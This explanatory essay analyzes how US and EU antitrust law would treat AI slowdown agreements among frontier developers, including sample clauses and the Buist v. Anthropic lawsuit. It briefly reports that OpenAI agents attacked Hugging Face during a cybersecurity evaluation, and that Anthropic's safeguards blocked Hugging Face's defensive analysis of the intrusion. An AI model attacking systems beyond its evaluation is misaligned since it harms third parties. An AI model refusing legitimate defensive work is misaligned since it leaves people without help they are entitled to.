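# Output caps and shared safety standards in AI slowdown agreements: how antitrust law tells them apart

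## What a slowdown agreement could contain and how antitrust law sorts it

In an AI slowdown agreement, rival developers promise to advance more slowly than each would alone. The parties would be frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Supporters want such an agreement because they think AI systems are advancing faster than research on how to control them. The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree on. American courts treat a bare agreement among rivals to produce less as among the most serious antitrust offenses, but they are far more tolerant of an agreement on how to make a product safely. Writers on AI policy disagree about which of these a slowdown resembles. Some consider any agreed slowdown a restriction on output, others think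 shared safety standards are already lawful, and a third group thinks companies may coordinate their pace only with the government's permission.

Competition gives AI companies a reason to seek an agreement. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework able to slow development. The signatories wrote that competitive pressure keeps any single company from slowing down first. A mutual promise to slow down would let each company keep its place, which it might lose by slowing alone. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, raised the question of whether such a promise would be legal in June, after Anthropic floated the idea of a coordinated and verified pause.

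### Seven sample clauses

"Slowdown" covers promises that look quite different when written down. In the samples below, a Participant is a frontier developer that has signed the agreement, X is a capability the parties have defined (such as breaking into a computer network unaided), and Y is a safeguard.

| Clause | Sample wording | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | No Participant shall train a model with more than 5×10^26 FLOP before the End Date. | Output cap |
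| Release freeze | No Participant shall release a new frontier model before the End Date. | Output cap |
| Testing rule | No Participant shall release a model until an independent evaluator has run the published set of tests on it. | Conduct standard |
| Safeguard rule | A Participant whose model reaches capability X shall release that model only with safeguard Y. | Conduct standard and if-then commitment |
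| Own-model pause | A Participant whose model reaches capability X shall stop work on that model until it has shown safeguard Y. | If-then commitment |
| Shared pause | When any Participant's model reaches capability X, all Participants shall stop comparable work. | If-then commitment |
| Waiting period | No Participant shall use a new frontier model to help build its successor until a set number of days has passed. | If-then commitment |

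An output cap is an agreement among competitors that directly limits how much they make, train or release, or when they do so. A release freeze is the clearest example. A compute cap applies one stage earlier, by limiting the computing power used to train a model. Developers measure that computing power by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, in training.

A conduct standard is an agreement on how a product must be tested, built or safeguarded. It does not set a quantity or a date. Under the testing rule, each developer still decides how large a model to train and when to submit it to the evaluator. A developer that prepares well may lose very little time.

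In an if-then commitment, developers promise to apply a stated measure once a model reaches a stated capability. The safeguard rule has this form, and it is also a conduct standard because the measure it requires is a safeguard. The two pauses have the same trigger but require developers to stop. Under the own-model pause, a developer whose model reaches X sets that model aside while its rivals continue, whereas under the shared pause all the developers stop work when one company's test shows that its model has reached X. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out a full scheme for a shared pause. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and when they find one in a developer's model, the other developers also pause related research and development. The developers then analyze the capability, put precautions in place, and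 resume only after meeting set safety thresholds.

The waiting period is the hardest clause to classify. It is a safety procedure triggered by a new model that advances the frontier, but it lasts a set number of days, which makes it look somewhat like a timetable. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

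### Both kinds in one proposal

Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposed quantity limits and safety standards together in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12. He argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. One reason he gave was that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. By pacing, Amodei means that companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He does not mean that companies would halt training.

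Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators, such as a team from the research group METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and the law firm Holland & Knight notes in an analysis of pacing agreements that the step requires no coordination among competitors. The third step is diplomacy with authoritarian governments. Amodei would begin with narrow matters, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and required testing before release, and might later seek a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The Indian Express reported that he considers a full global pause unlikely because governments could hardly verify it.

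The second step raises the antitrust problem, because frontier companies in democratic countries would coordinate on "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress." That phrase combines a conduct standard with something very close to an output cap. Holland & Knight gives examples of both. The standards could take the form of capability checkpoints. Once a model can, for example, exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to satisfy specified alignment certifications before developing or deploying it further. This roughly combines the safeguard rule with the own-model pause. The limits could apply to the amount of computing power in training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. The compute cap is a version of the first limit, and the waiting period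 is a version of the third. A limit on training runs could be a conduct standard or an output cap, depending on whether the agreement specifies what monitoring each run must have or how many runs a company may start.

Amodei admits that limits on inputs may be "gameable," according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. A developer that has promised to use only so much computing power can still get a stronger model from the same number of operations by improving its algorithms and data. Voluntary standards have a different gap, since a company can decline to join. In a passage that *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative quotes in order to attack it, Amodei calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing because it also covers the unwilling. But he writes elsewhere in his essay that legislation is slow, so companies should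 set standards together in the meantime. He expects this to go better if evaluators are already on site to check compliance.

The remaining weakness is legal. He says some of the coordination that would most help with pacing is "legally challenging" and will need government support, which a footnote specifies as government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. It is not entirely clear what he wants waived. The Indian Express, in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes him as asking for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes the request as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Neither description plainly covers companies adopting a limit and keeping to it. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid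 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, however, said the company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* that those talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow or halt development. Lehane and Amodei may therefore not disagree, since they may have had different clauses in mind.

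### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust statute of 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." Read literally, those words would cover almost any contract, because a buyer who commits to one seller stops shopping among the others. The Supreme Court has long read them to cover only unreasonable restraints, and most of the case law is about how to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

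A plaintiff must first prove an agreement, meaning that at least two independent firms committed themselves to a common scheme. The agreement need not be written, and a jury may infer it from circumstances, but similar behavior alone is not enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that relied on the fact that regional telephone companies had all stayed out of one another's territories, because each could have had its own reasons for doing so.

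For this reason, Section 1 does not apply to a developer that slows down alone, even if its customers wanted the next model sooner. OpenAI paused part of its training after the July incident. In November, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. According to public accounts, neither company promised a rival anything in return.

The legal risk grows when executives answer one another in public. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX joined Amodei's call on the day he made it. Saying that the industry should slow down doesn't commit a company to a date, but if several of these companies later delayed their models by similar amounts, a plaintiff would quote the statements as evidence of an understanding. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, has also used a separate statute, Section 5 of the FTC Act, against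 companies that merely invited a competitor to collude.

Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the court must choose how closely to examine it. Under the per se rule, judges condemn certain types of agreement without inquiring into their effects or the reasons for them. Holland & Knight lists these types as price fixing, market allocation, bid rigging and output restrictions. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), major oil companies had bought surplus gasoline from small refiners to keep it from lowering the market price. They wanted to argue that they had ended ruinous competition and that the resulting prices were fair, but the Court held that neither point was a defense. Judges justify the rule by saying that they have seen enough such agreements to expect harm nearly every time, and that a trial about effects would be expensive and seldom change the verdict. The rule also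 lets companies know in advance which agreements are illegal.

Much then depends on how a court classifies the agreement. Courts reserve the per se rule for naked restraints, which limit competition without serving any wider productive cooperation among the parties. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), thousands of composers had in effect agreed on a price by selling their songs together through a single blanket license. The Supreme Court refused to condemn the arrangement per se because a license to the whole repertory was a product that no composer could have offered alone. Holland & Knight similarly argues that a judge will view companies that announce "we will collectively slow capability development" very differently from companies that invest jointly in safety research and set their own timelines. The firm adds that once a court has classified an agreement as a naked restraint, a safety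 justification is unlikely to save it.

Agreements outside the per se categories go to the rule of reason, under which courts judge an agreement by its actual effects on competition and its competitive justifications. The classic statement is in *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918), where the Court upheld an exchange's rule on the price at which members could buy certain grain after trading hours. Justice Brandeis wrote that judges should ask whether a restraint merely regulates competition, and perhaps promotes it, or suppresses it. Modern courts have turned that open question into three steps, which the Supreme Court set out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

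1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in a defined market.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must show a procompetitive reason for the restraint.
3. If they do, the plaintiff must show that they could reasonably have achieved the same benefit by means less harmful to competition.

A business customer challenging the testing rule would first have to define a market, perhaps for access to frontier models, and prove that the rule raised prices there, held back supply or kept out a smaller developer that could not afford the tests. The developers might answer that buyers are more willing to buy, and can compare products more easily, when an independent evaluator has examined every model. The customer could then reply that publishing each company's own test results would have reassured buyers just as well, or that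 the evaluator took ten weeks to do two weeks of work. Some appeals courts then weigh the harm against the benefit.

Most plaintiffs in rule-of-reason cases lose at the first step because they don't prove an anticompetitive effect. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court cited a count showing that this had happened in 809 of 897 decisions since 1977, or about 90 percent. Under the per se rule, plaintiffs don't have to prove that effect. This difference suggests why the choice between the two rules is "outcome-determinative" for pacing agreements, as Holland & Knight puts it.

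The "quick look" is an abbreviated inquiry that falls between the two. A court uses it when the harm is obvious from the agreement itself but something about the industry makes automatic condemnation unsafe. The court presumes the harm and turns straight to the defendants' reasons. The leading example, *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), concerned an output cap that American universities had agreed to place on the number of televised college football games. The Supreme Court said that it would ordinarily condemn such a limit per se, but it did not do so here because a sports league cannot exist unless competitors agree on some things. It still struck the limit down without a full market study, because none of the universities' reasons held up. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Court limited this method. It found that a dental association's restrictions on advertising were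 not so plainly harmful that a court could skip the proof of effects, because the restrictions might have protected patients from misleading claims.

A developer that signed a doubtful clause could face action from federal agencies, states and private plaintiffs. The Department of Justice can bring civil suits, and it can prosecute naked restraints as crimes, with prison terms of up to ten years for individuals. The FTC can bring civil proceedings. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September 2026, as a personal opinion, that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption together. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents and under their own states' statutes. Any person or business injured by the violation can sue for three times the proven loss, known as treble damages, plus attorneys' fees.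 If customers proved that an unlawful release freeze had cost them $200 million, the court would award $600 million, and they could collect all of it from any one participant. A private assurance from the Justice Department that it will not prosecute does not bind the states or private plaintiffs.

### The European counterpart

European Union law draws a similar line. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and looser "concerted practices" between companies that have as their object or effect the restriction of competition. Its examples include agreements that limit or control production or "technical development," and the latter phrase closely fits an AI slowdown. A restriction by object is so harmful by its nature that the authority need not prove effects. For a restriction by effect, the authority must show how the agreement has affected,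 or probably will affect, competition that would otherwise exist. The greatest difference from American law is the exemption in Article 101(3), which applies if the companies prove that their agreement improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition survives. In principle even a restriction by object can qualify, although companies rarely succeed with this argument, while American defendants under the per se rule have no equivalent exemption.

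### Ninety days under two rules

Suppose a developer has a frontier model ready for release on March 1. If it has signed a release freeze that ends on May 30, it waits 90 days. If it has signed the testing rule instead, it also waits 90 days when the independent evaluator starts on March 1 and needs that long to work through the published tests. Customers go without the model for the same time in both cases, and rivals bound by the same clause may wait just as long to release their own models. Yet customers who sued over the freeze could ask the court to condemn it on proof of the agreement alone, while customers who sued over the testing rule would have to prove harm to competition in a defined market and then answer the developers' reasons for the rule.

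## The view that any agreed slowdown is an output restriction

Critics who regard any agreed slowdown as a cartel would object to both clauses if the rivals signed them in order to slow down. They argue that competitors who promise one another to advance more slowly have agreed to supply less than they would under competition, even if the contract labels the promise a safety measure. Each company may stop training on its own for any reason, but it may not promise to stop in exchange for the same promise from its rivals.

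The argument is that frontier developers have to keep improving their models because they charge for access to the best ones, and customers can switch when a competitor's model becomes better. If the developers all agree to improve more slowly, customers wait longer for better models, while each company keeps charging for its old one with less fear of losing customers. A release freeze can have this effect, and so can a long enough list of tests. Since the companies write the contract, they would choose whichever wording the courts treated most leniently. Makers of chemicals, aircraft and drugs could then do the same, because their products are dangerous too.

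### Gasoline, college football and appointed lawyers

In *Socony-Vacuum*, the Supreme Court found that oil companies had fixed prices even though they never agreed on a price. Small refiners' surplus gasoline was pulling down the spot price (the price for immediate delivery), and prices in the major companies' contracts with wholesalers followed the spot price. Each major company therefore took on one or more of those refiners as "dancing partners" and bought gasoline from them. The Court condemned any combination formed "for the purpose and with the effect of raising, depressing, fixing, pegging, or stabilizing" a price. It thought it irrelevant that buyers and sellers in the spot market still competed to some extent, because the companies had removed some of the gasoline that would otherwise have helped to set the price. It added in a footnote that such a conspiracy is illegal even if its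 members have not yet acted on it and lack the power to make it work.

A compute cap or a release freeze would not mention subscription prices either. Critics can say that it works the same way, by keeping off the market something that would have forced prices down or quality up. If a developer argues that AI is too new or unusual for the per se rule, they can also quote the Court's statement that the Sherman Act sets "one uniform rule applicable to all industries alike" for price fixing. The comparison is weaker with respect to purpose. The oil companies bought gasoline to support its price, whereas developers would say that they were slowing down to make their models safe and that any effect on price was incidental.

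*NCAA v. Board of Regents* supports the critics because the television plan in that case limited output itself. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), through which American universities organize sports, allowed each football team only six televised appearances in two years. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia, which could have sold more games, sued. The Supreme Court put agreed limits on output in the same class as price fixing because both are so likely to harm competition. The trial court had found that, without the plan, broadcasters would have shown more games and paid less for them. Viewer demand could not increase the number of games shown because the universities had set it beforehand.

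The Court still used the rule of reason, because teams need some agreements, such as the rules of the game and who may play, to have anything to sell. But it asked whether this limit helped to produce college football, and decided that it did not. The NCAA had argued, for example, that televised games would reduce ticket sales, which the Court saw as a fear that live games would lose customers to a competing product.

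Unlike the teams in a sports league, frontier developers can make their products independently. Anthropic and OpenAI already train and sell models in competition with each other. The critics therefore conclude that the exception for leagues does not apply, and that a release freeze is the kind of limit the Court would ordinarily have condemned. This seems right for a release freeze, but it is less certain for clauses that restrict earlier stages of development, since customers buy models rather than the arithmetic operations used to train them.

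Developers would probably answer that their motives were good. The Supreme Court dealt with good motives in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), a case about roughly a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly defended people too poor to pay. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour outside it. In September 1983 they stopped taking new cases, and within about two weeks the city agreed to pay $35 for all hours. The Court was willing to assume that the old rates had been too low and that the higher ones gave poor defendants better representation. It still held the boycott illegal per se. The Court compared the per se rule with speed limits and bans on stunt flying over crowded areas, which the state may enforce against a driver or pilot who hurt nobody. It also adopted a lower court's remark that the "constriction of supply is the essence of 'price-fixing,'"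 whether the parties agree on the price or on the quantity.

Developers have one real ground for distinguishing this case. The lawyers wanted more money for themselves, and the Court relied on that fact when it refused to treat their boycott as protected political protest. Developers could agree to an AI slowdown without asking for higher prices. Critics can reply that the developers would still gain commercially, because the purpose of a mutual promise is to keep each company from losing customers when it slows down.

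The lawyers could lawfully have lobbied the city for a raise. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, companies do not violate the Sherman Act by jointly petitioning the government, even for a law that would hurt their competitors. But the lawyers could not lawfully agree to withhold their services until the city gave in. Similarly, AI companies could lawfully join in asking Congress to limit the pace of AI development, but an agreement to observe such a limit until Congress acts would need some other defense.

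### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four subscribers took this argument to court on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, No. 3:26-cv-10693, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Levine (2026) describes the case in detail in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. The plaintiffs are in Florida and California, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, and the only claim is that they violated Section 1.

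Plaintiffs in cartel cases usually have to reconstruct a secret deal, but these plaintiffs say the defendants' deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptances. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that they cite only executives' public statements and press reports, and no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes.

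| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Statement or act that the plaintiffs cite |
|---|---|---|
| July | Senior staff of several developers | A joint statement that companies face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" |
| September 12 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Call for "industry-wide coordination" and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" |
| September 12, about an hour later | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" |
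| September 12 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," with a commitment to the first step of the plan |
| September 12 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Praise for the essay as the right path, linked to a standards body he had proposed two months earlier |
| September 14 | Sam Altman | AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" |
| September 15 | Chris Lehane, OpenAI | Confirmation that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had worked together for several weeks |

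The plaintiffs also allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July. They rely, too, on the sequence of two statements in September. Amodei first wrote that certain safety conversations would need a waiver, and Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one. According to Stan, the plaintiffs offer the first statement as proof that the companies understood the antitrust risk and the second as proof of intent. They add that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency has required the companies to do any of this.

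Subscription prices have not risen, so the plaintiffs needed another theory of harm. They say a subscriber pays for both the current model and the seller's continuing improvements to it. If the companies agree to improve their models more slowly but charge the same monthly fee, the subscriber gets less for the money. The plaintiffs call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge." They admit it has not appeared yet, because models take months to build and the alleged agreement dates only from September, but they argue that the agreement has already changed each company's incentives to invest in and release improvements.

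The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" by which companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability." They do not object if a company slows its own progress for safety, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), or if companies ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They also do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, says that AI could kill everyone if private agreements among the largest for-profit companies control its safety.

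This restraint is legally shrewd. After *Trial Lawyers*, the plaintiffs don't need to show that Amodei was insincere, and a jury might well believe him. They can concede the danger and still argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous," a phrase that appears in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The phrase closely follows *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which the Supreme Court refused to let engineers ban competitive bidding on public safety grounds.

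The plaintiffs want a jury trial, treble damages and an injunction against the alleged agreement. The defendants' first responses were due in mid-October. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed, Koenig (2026) reported on October 27. In the latest reported ruling, in November, a judge refused to let SpaceXAI split off, keeping the four companies in one lawsuit (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling did not settle whether the plaintiffs have described a violation of Section 1, which a court would normally decide first on a motion to dismiss.

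### Opponents of monopoly and critics on the right

Some of the opposition comes from writers whose main concern is corporate concentration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse." Writing in Washington Monthly, they also propose a structure for AI safety talks until "real leadership" arrives in Washington. They therefore object to the exemption but not to every conversation between rivals, a narrower position than the claim that any coordination on safety is a cartel.

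The American Conservative, criticizing the plan from the right, argues that AI companies would benefit from it financially. They lose money, it says, because they have to keep spending on training to keep up with one another, and pacing would let them cut this spending without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them. The magazine notes that OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026 despite record revenue. It also expects new rules to burden small companies more than large ones, and suspects that the real targets may be the makers of open-source models, which anyone can download and run. It says that after the July attack, Hugging Face had to analyze the intrusion with an open-source model, GLM, because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked the work.

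The magazine draws two parallels from economic history. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted a plan for trade associations that would keep prices up, and it helped to inspire the National Recovery Administration. Swope tried to limit the plan to companies with at least 50 employees, which the magazine compares to a "frontier" threshold. The second parallel is with railroad owners, who lobbied for published rates, according to the magazine, because secret rebates to shippers had been undermining their cartels and a published rate made it easy to see who was cheating. The magazine thinks that outside evaluators who verify each developer's commitments would make cheating in an AI cartel just as easy to see.

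The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* argued that federal officials had known about and approved their buying program, which had grown up under the same recovery legislation. The Supreme Court replied that officials' knowledge or even tacit approval of the program did not give the companies immunity. Informal approval from the White House would therefore not protect an AI slowdown under Section 1. The railroad comparison is less exact. A published rate shows a rival the price it has to match, but an evaluator could confirm that a model has passed its tests without revealing when the next training run starts. Evaluators would help a cartel only if the developers had also agreed on something like a date or a compute limit and let the evaluators report on it.

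A slowdown also might not protect the companies that sign it. If only the largest developers slowed down, makers of open-source models could catch up, and customers would have more reason to leave. To keep its customers, the group would need its rivals to slow down too, probably through regulation. That may be why The American Conservative spends so much of its attack on regulation and on a possible agreement with China, which could restrain cheap Chinese models. But companies may lawfully lobby for such rules, even for selfish reasons, so much of this critique is an argument for Congress rather than a court applying Section 1.

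Other critics reject the plan for different reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. It also quotes a complaint in China Daily about a "club" that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list. China Daily's concern is that the plan excludes China, and The American Conservative has the opposite concern.

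### Proving an agreement from public statements

A public agreement can still be a conspiracy. If one airline publicly offered to cancel a tenth of its flights provided its rivals did the same, and they publicly accepted, a court would easily find one. The *Buist* plaintiffs can also point to executives who answered a named proposal within hours, which puts them in a better position than the *Twombly* plaintiffs, who could show only that companies had behaved alike.

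None of the September statements sets terms such as a date, a compute limit or a number of models. "Dario is right" does not commit SpaceXAI to any action, so nobody could tell from that post whether the company later broke its word. Altman's reply does contain a commitment, but only to admit outside evaluators. People can share an opinion about what an industry ought to do without promising one another to do it.

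An airline lawsuit shows what might fill the gap. Passengers accused the four largest American airlines of keeping seats scarce, relying partly on executives' public praise for "capacity discipline," and in 2016 a federal judge in Washington allowed the case to proceed. But those passengers could point to years when the airlines had restrained capacity, while the *Buist* plaintiffs sued before any defendant could have done much after September 12. Anthropic's November decision to delay its next training run gives the *Buist* plaintiffs a first event to investigate. They would still have to connect it to a promise, since a company worried about its own models has a reason to wait whatever its rivals do.

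The July statement is difficult for them to use as evidence. According to The Korea Times, its signatories called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, and *Noerr-Pennington* protects that kind of petitioning. A court may admit such a statement to show why the companies might have wanted an agreement, but the statement itself can't be the violation.

The exchange about a waiver is also weaker evidence than the plaintiffs suggest. A cautious company may ask for clearance because the law is unclear, and if courts treated the request as a confession, companies would learn not to ask. Altman may have refused to wait because he meant to go ahead despite the risk, or because he thought the work he had in mind was already legal.

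### Harm before any model is late

In *Atlantic Richfield v. USA Petroleum* (1990), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs must show an injury caused by the loss of competition even when the restraint is illegal per se, so the plaintiffs in *Buist* would have to show one too. Consumers who overpay meet this requirement, and lower quality at the same price can be a form of overpayment. The plaintiffs' theory is therefore reasonable, but their loss would be hard to measure.

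Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, and an economist testifies that slower improvements make the subscription worth only $17. The overcharge is $3 a month, or $9 after trebling. To defend the $17 figure, the economist would have to say when each company would have released its next model without the agreement and how much better that model would have been. She would also have to separate the agreement's effect from other causes of delay, such as OpenAI's own reasons to pause training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Finally, she would have to price an improvement that one subscriber might use every day for programming and another might never notice.

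The request for an injunction suits an early lawsuit better, because the Clayton Act, which governs private antitrust suits, allows one against threatened harm. The plaintiffs need only show that the agreement is likely to injure them unless a judge stops it. But an injunction must describe what it forbids. An order against "slowing down" would be far too vague, and one against all meetings between the companies would stop lawful safety work. A court could more sensibly forbid the defendants to exchange training schedules or agree on release dates, though the plaintiffs would first have to show a real prospect of the defendants doing so.

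The Justice Department does not have to prove that a customer was harmed, and under *Socony-Vacuum* the agreement is itself the offense. It could therefore prosecute the companies for a written release freeze on the day they signed it, long before any subscriber could calculate damages.

### Evaluators, standards and pace

The cartel view also depends on treating an endorsement of safety measures as an endorsement of delay. That reading fits Amodei fairly well, since he explicitly asked for limits on the rate of progress. Hassabis tied his support to a standards body, which could write tests without setting a timetable. Altman falls somewhere between them. He said that progress should be slower, but the rest of what he said sounds more like testing than a freeze. He promised to let evaluators in, and Tom's Hardware quotes him as welcoming a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements"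 and offering to begin "the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption.

The plaintiffs close this gap partly by paraphrasing Altman. He said that progress should be slower "than it otherwise could be," but they describe an agreement that progress should be slower "than competition would otherwise produce." Altman's wording covers a company that holds a model back for an extra month of tests, even if it decided to do so alone. The plaintiffs' wording describes a restraint on competition, which they have to prove.

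If every agreed measure that takes time were an output cap, nearly every shared safety standard would be one. Testing a new electrical appliance delays its sale, but courts do not condemn product testing per se for that reason. The cartel view would be easier to defend if the test were whether the rivals would still want the clause with instant compliance. Developers would have good reason to keep the testing rule even if an evaluator could finish in an afternoon, because they would still learn whether the model was dangerous, whereas a release freeze that delayed nothing would be pointless to them.

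The working group may therefore matter more to *Buist* than anything the executives posted. The plaintiffs know the group existed but apparently don't know what its members discussed. Notes in which engineers compared ways to test for hacking ability would help the defendants. A shared calendar of training runs would give the plaintiffs the terms that the public statements lack.

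## The view that shared safety standards are already lawful

In most industries that make dangerous products, engineers from rival companies compare test methods and often write a common standard. American courts usually judge such standards under the rule of reason, and people who think AI developers need no antitrust exemption rely on this. If they are right, OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals could sign the testing rule or the safeguard rule now, and anyone who sued over it would first have to prove harm to competition. Chris Lehane would also have been right that OpenAI's talks with its rivals needed no waiver, as long as the talks covered only such rules.

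A standard does restrict what companies sell. In the leading case, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court described an agreement on a product standard as "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products." Courts accept the restriction because it gives buyers information they would struggle to get alone. A homeowner can't test the wiring in a wall, and a hospital that pays for an AI model can't easily find out whether an outsider could trick the model into revealing patient records. A shared test gives both of them this information, whereas a release freeze gives them none.

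### A packed vote on plastic conduit

The dispute in *Allied Tube* began at the National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members from industry, insurance, firefighting, labor, universities and government. It publishes the National Electrical Code. Many state and local governments adopted the code as law almost unchanged, and many insurers, inspectors and contractors rejected products that did not meet it.

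In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. Indian Head had begun to sell plastic conduit and asked the association to approve it. The company said plastic conduit bent more easily and cost less to install. There was a scientific reason for caution, since the plastic might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. One of the association's professional panels still approved the proposal, which then needed only a simple majority at the annual meeting.

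Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against the proposal. They recruited 230 people, including the wife of a sales director, and spent more than $100,000 on memberships and attendance. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke in the debate, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

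The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules, and the jury accepted that Allied Tube had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. Applying the rule of reason, the jury still found Allied Tube liable because it had subverted the standard-setting process and harmed competition. The jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million before trebling.

Allied Tube then claimed protection under *Noerr-Pennington*, arguing that influencing the code was a way of influencing the governments that adopt it. The Supreme Court rejected this seven to two, because a private association whose voters include competitors is not a legislature. Justice Brennan also explained why courts tolerate private standards, writing that safety standards can have "significant procompetitive advantages" when they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps members who would gain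 from less competition from biasing the result. Because of this potential, most lower courts had judged such standards under the rule of reason. The passage describes what lower courts were doing and does not settle the matter, since the Court had dropped the question of liability from the case. It is still the best authority that supporters of shared AI standards have.

It also shows developers how to write the testing rule. If the four largest developers chose the tests among themselves and a smaller company's model failed, that company could compare itself to Indian Head. The developers would be in a stronger position if outside scientists and customers held most of the votes and the group published its reasons for each test. Sincerity would not be enough to protect them, since Allied Tube was partly sincere, nor would strictly following the group's own rules.

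### When refusal of approval becomes a boycott

A failed test is much more serious for a manufacturer if other companies then refuse to deal with it. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), a maker of gas heaters sued a trade association and ten of its members, including pipeline companies, gas distributors and competing manufacturers. The association tested burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners had submitted its burner twice without success. It alleged that the tests were not objective, that competitors influenced the results, and that its burner was at least as safe as approved ones.

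The gas companies' refusal to supply gas made this a boycott. According to the complaint, they would not supply gas for a burner without the seal, so a Chicago household could buy a Radiant burner but not get gas for it. The lower courts dismissed the case because Radiant had not shown harm to the public at large. The Supreme Court reversed, treating the alleged refusal as a kind of restraint that the Sherman Act forbids even without proof of such harm. The Court was ruling on a complaint, so nobody had yet proved that the tests were rigged.

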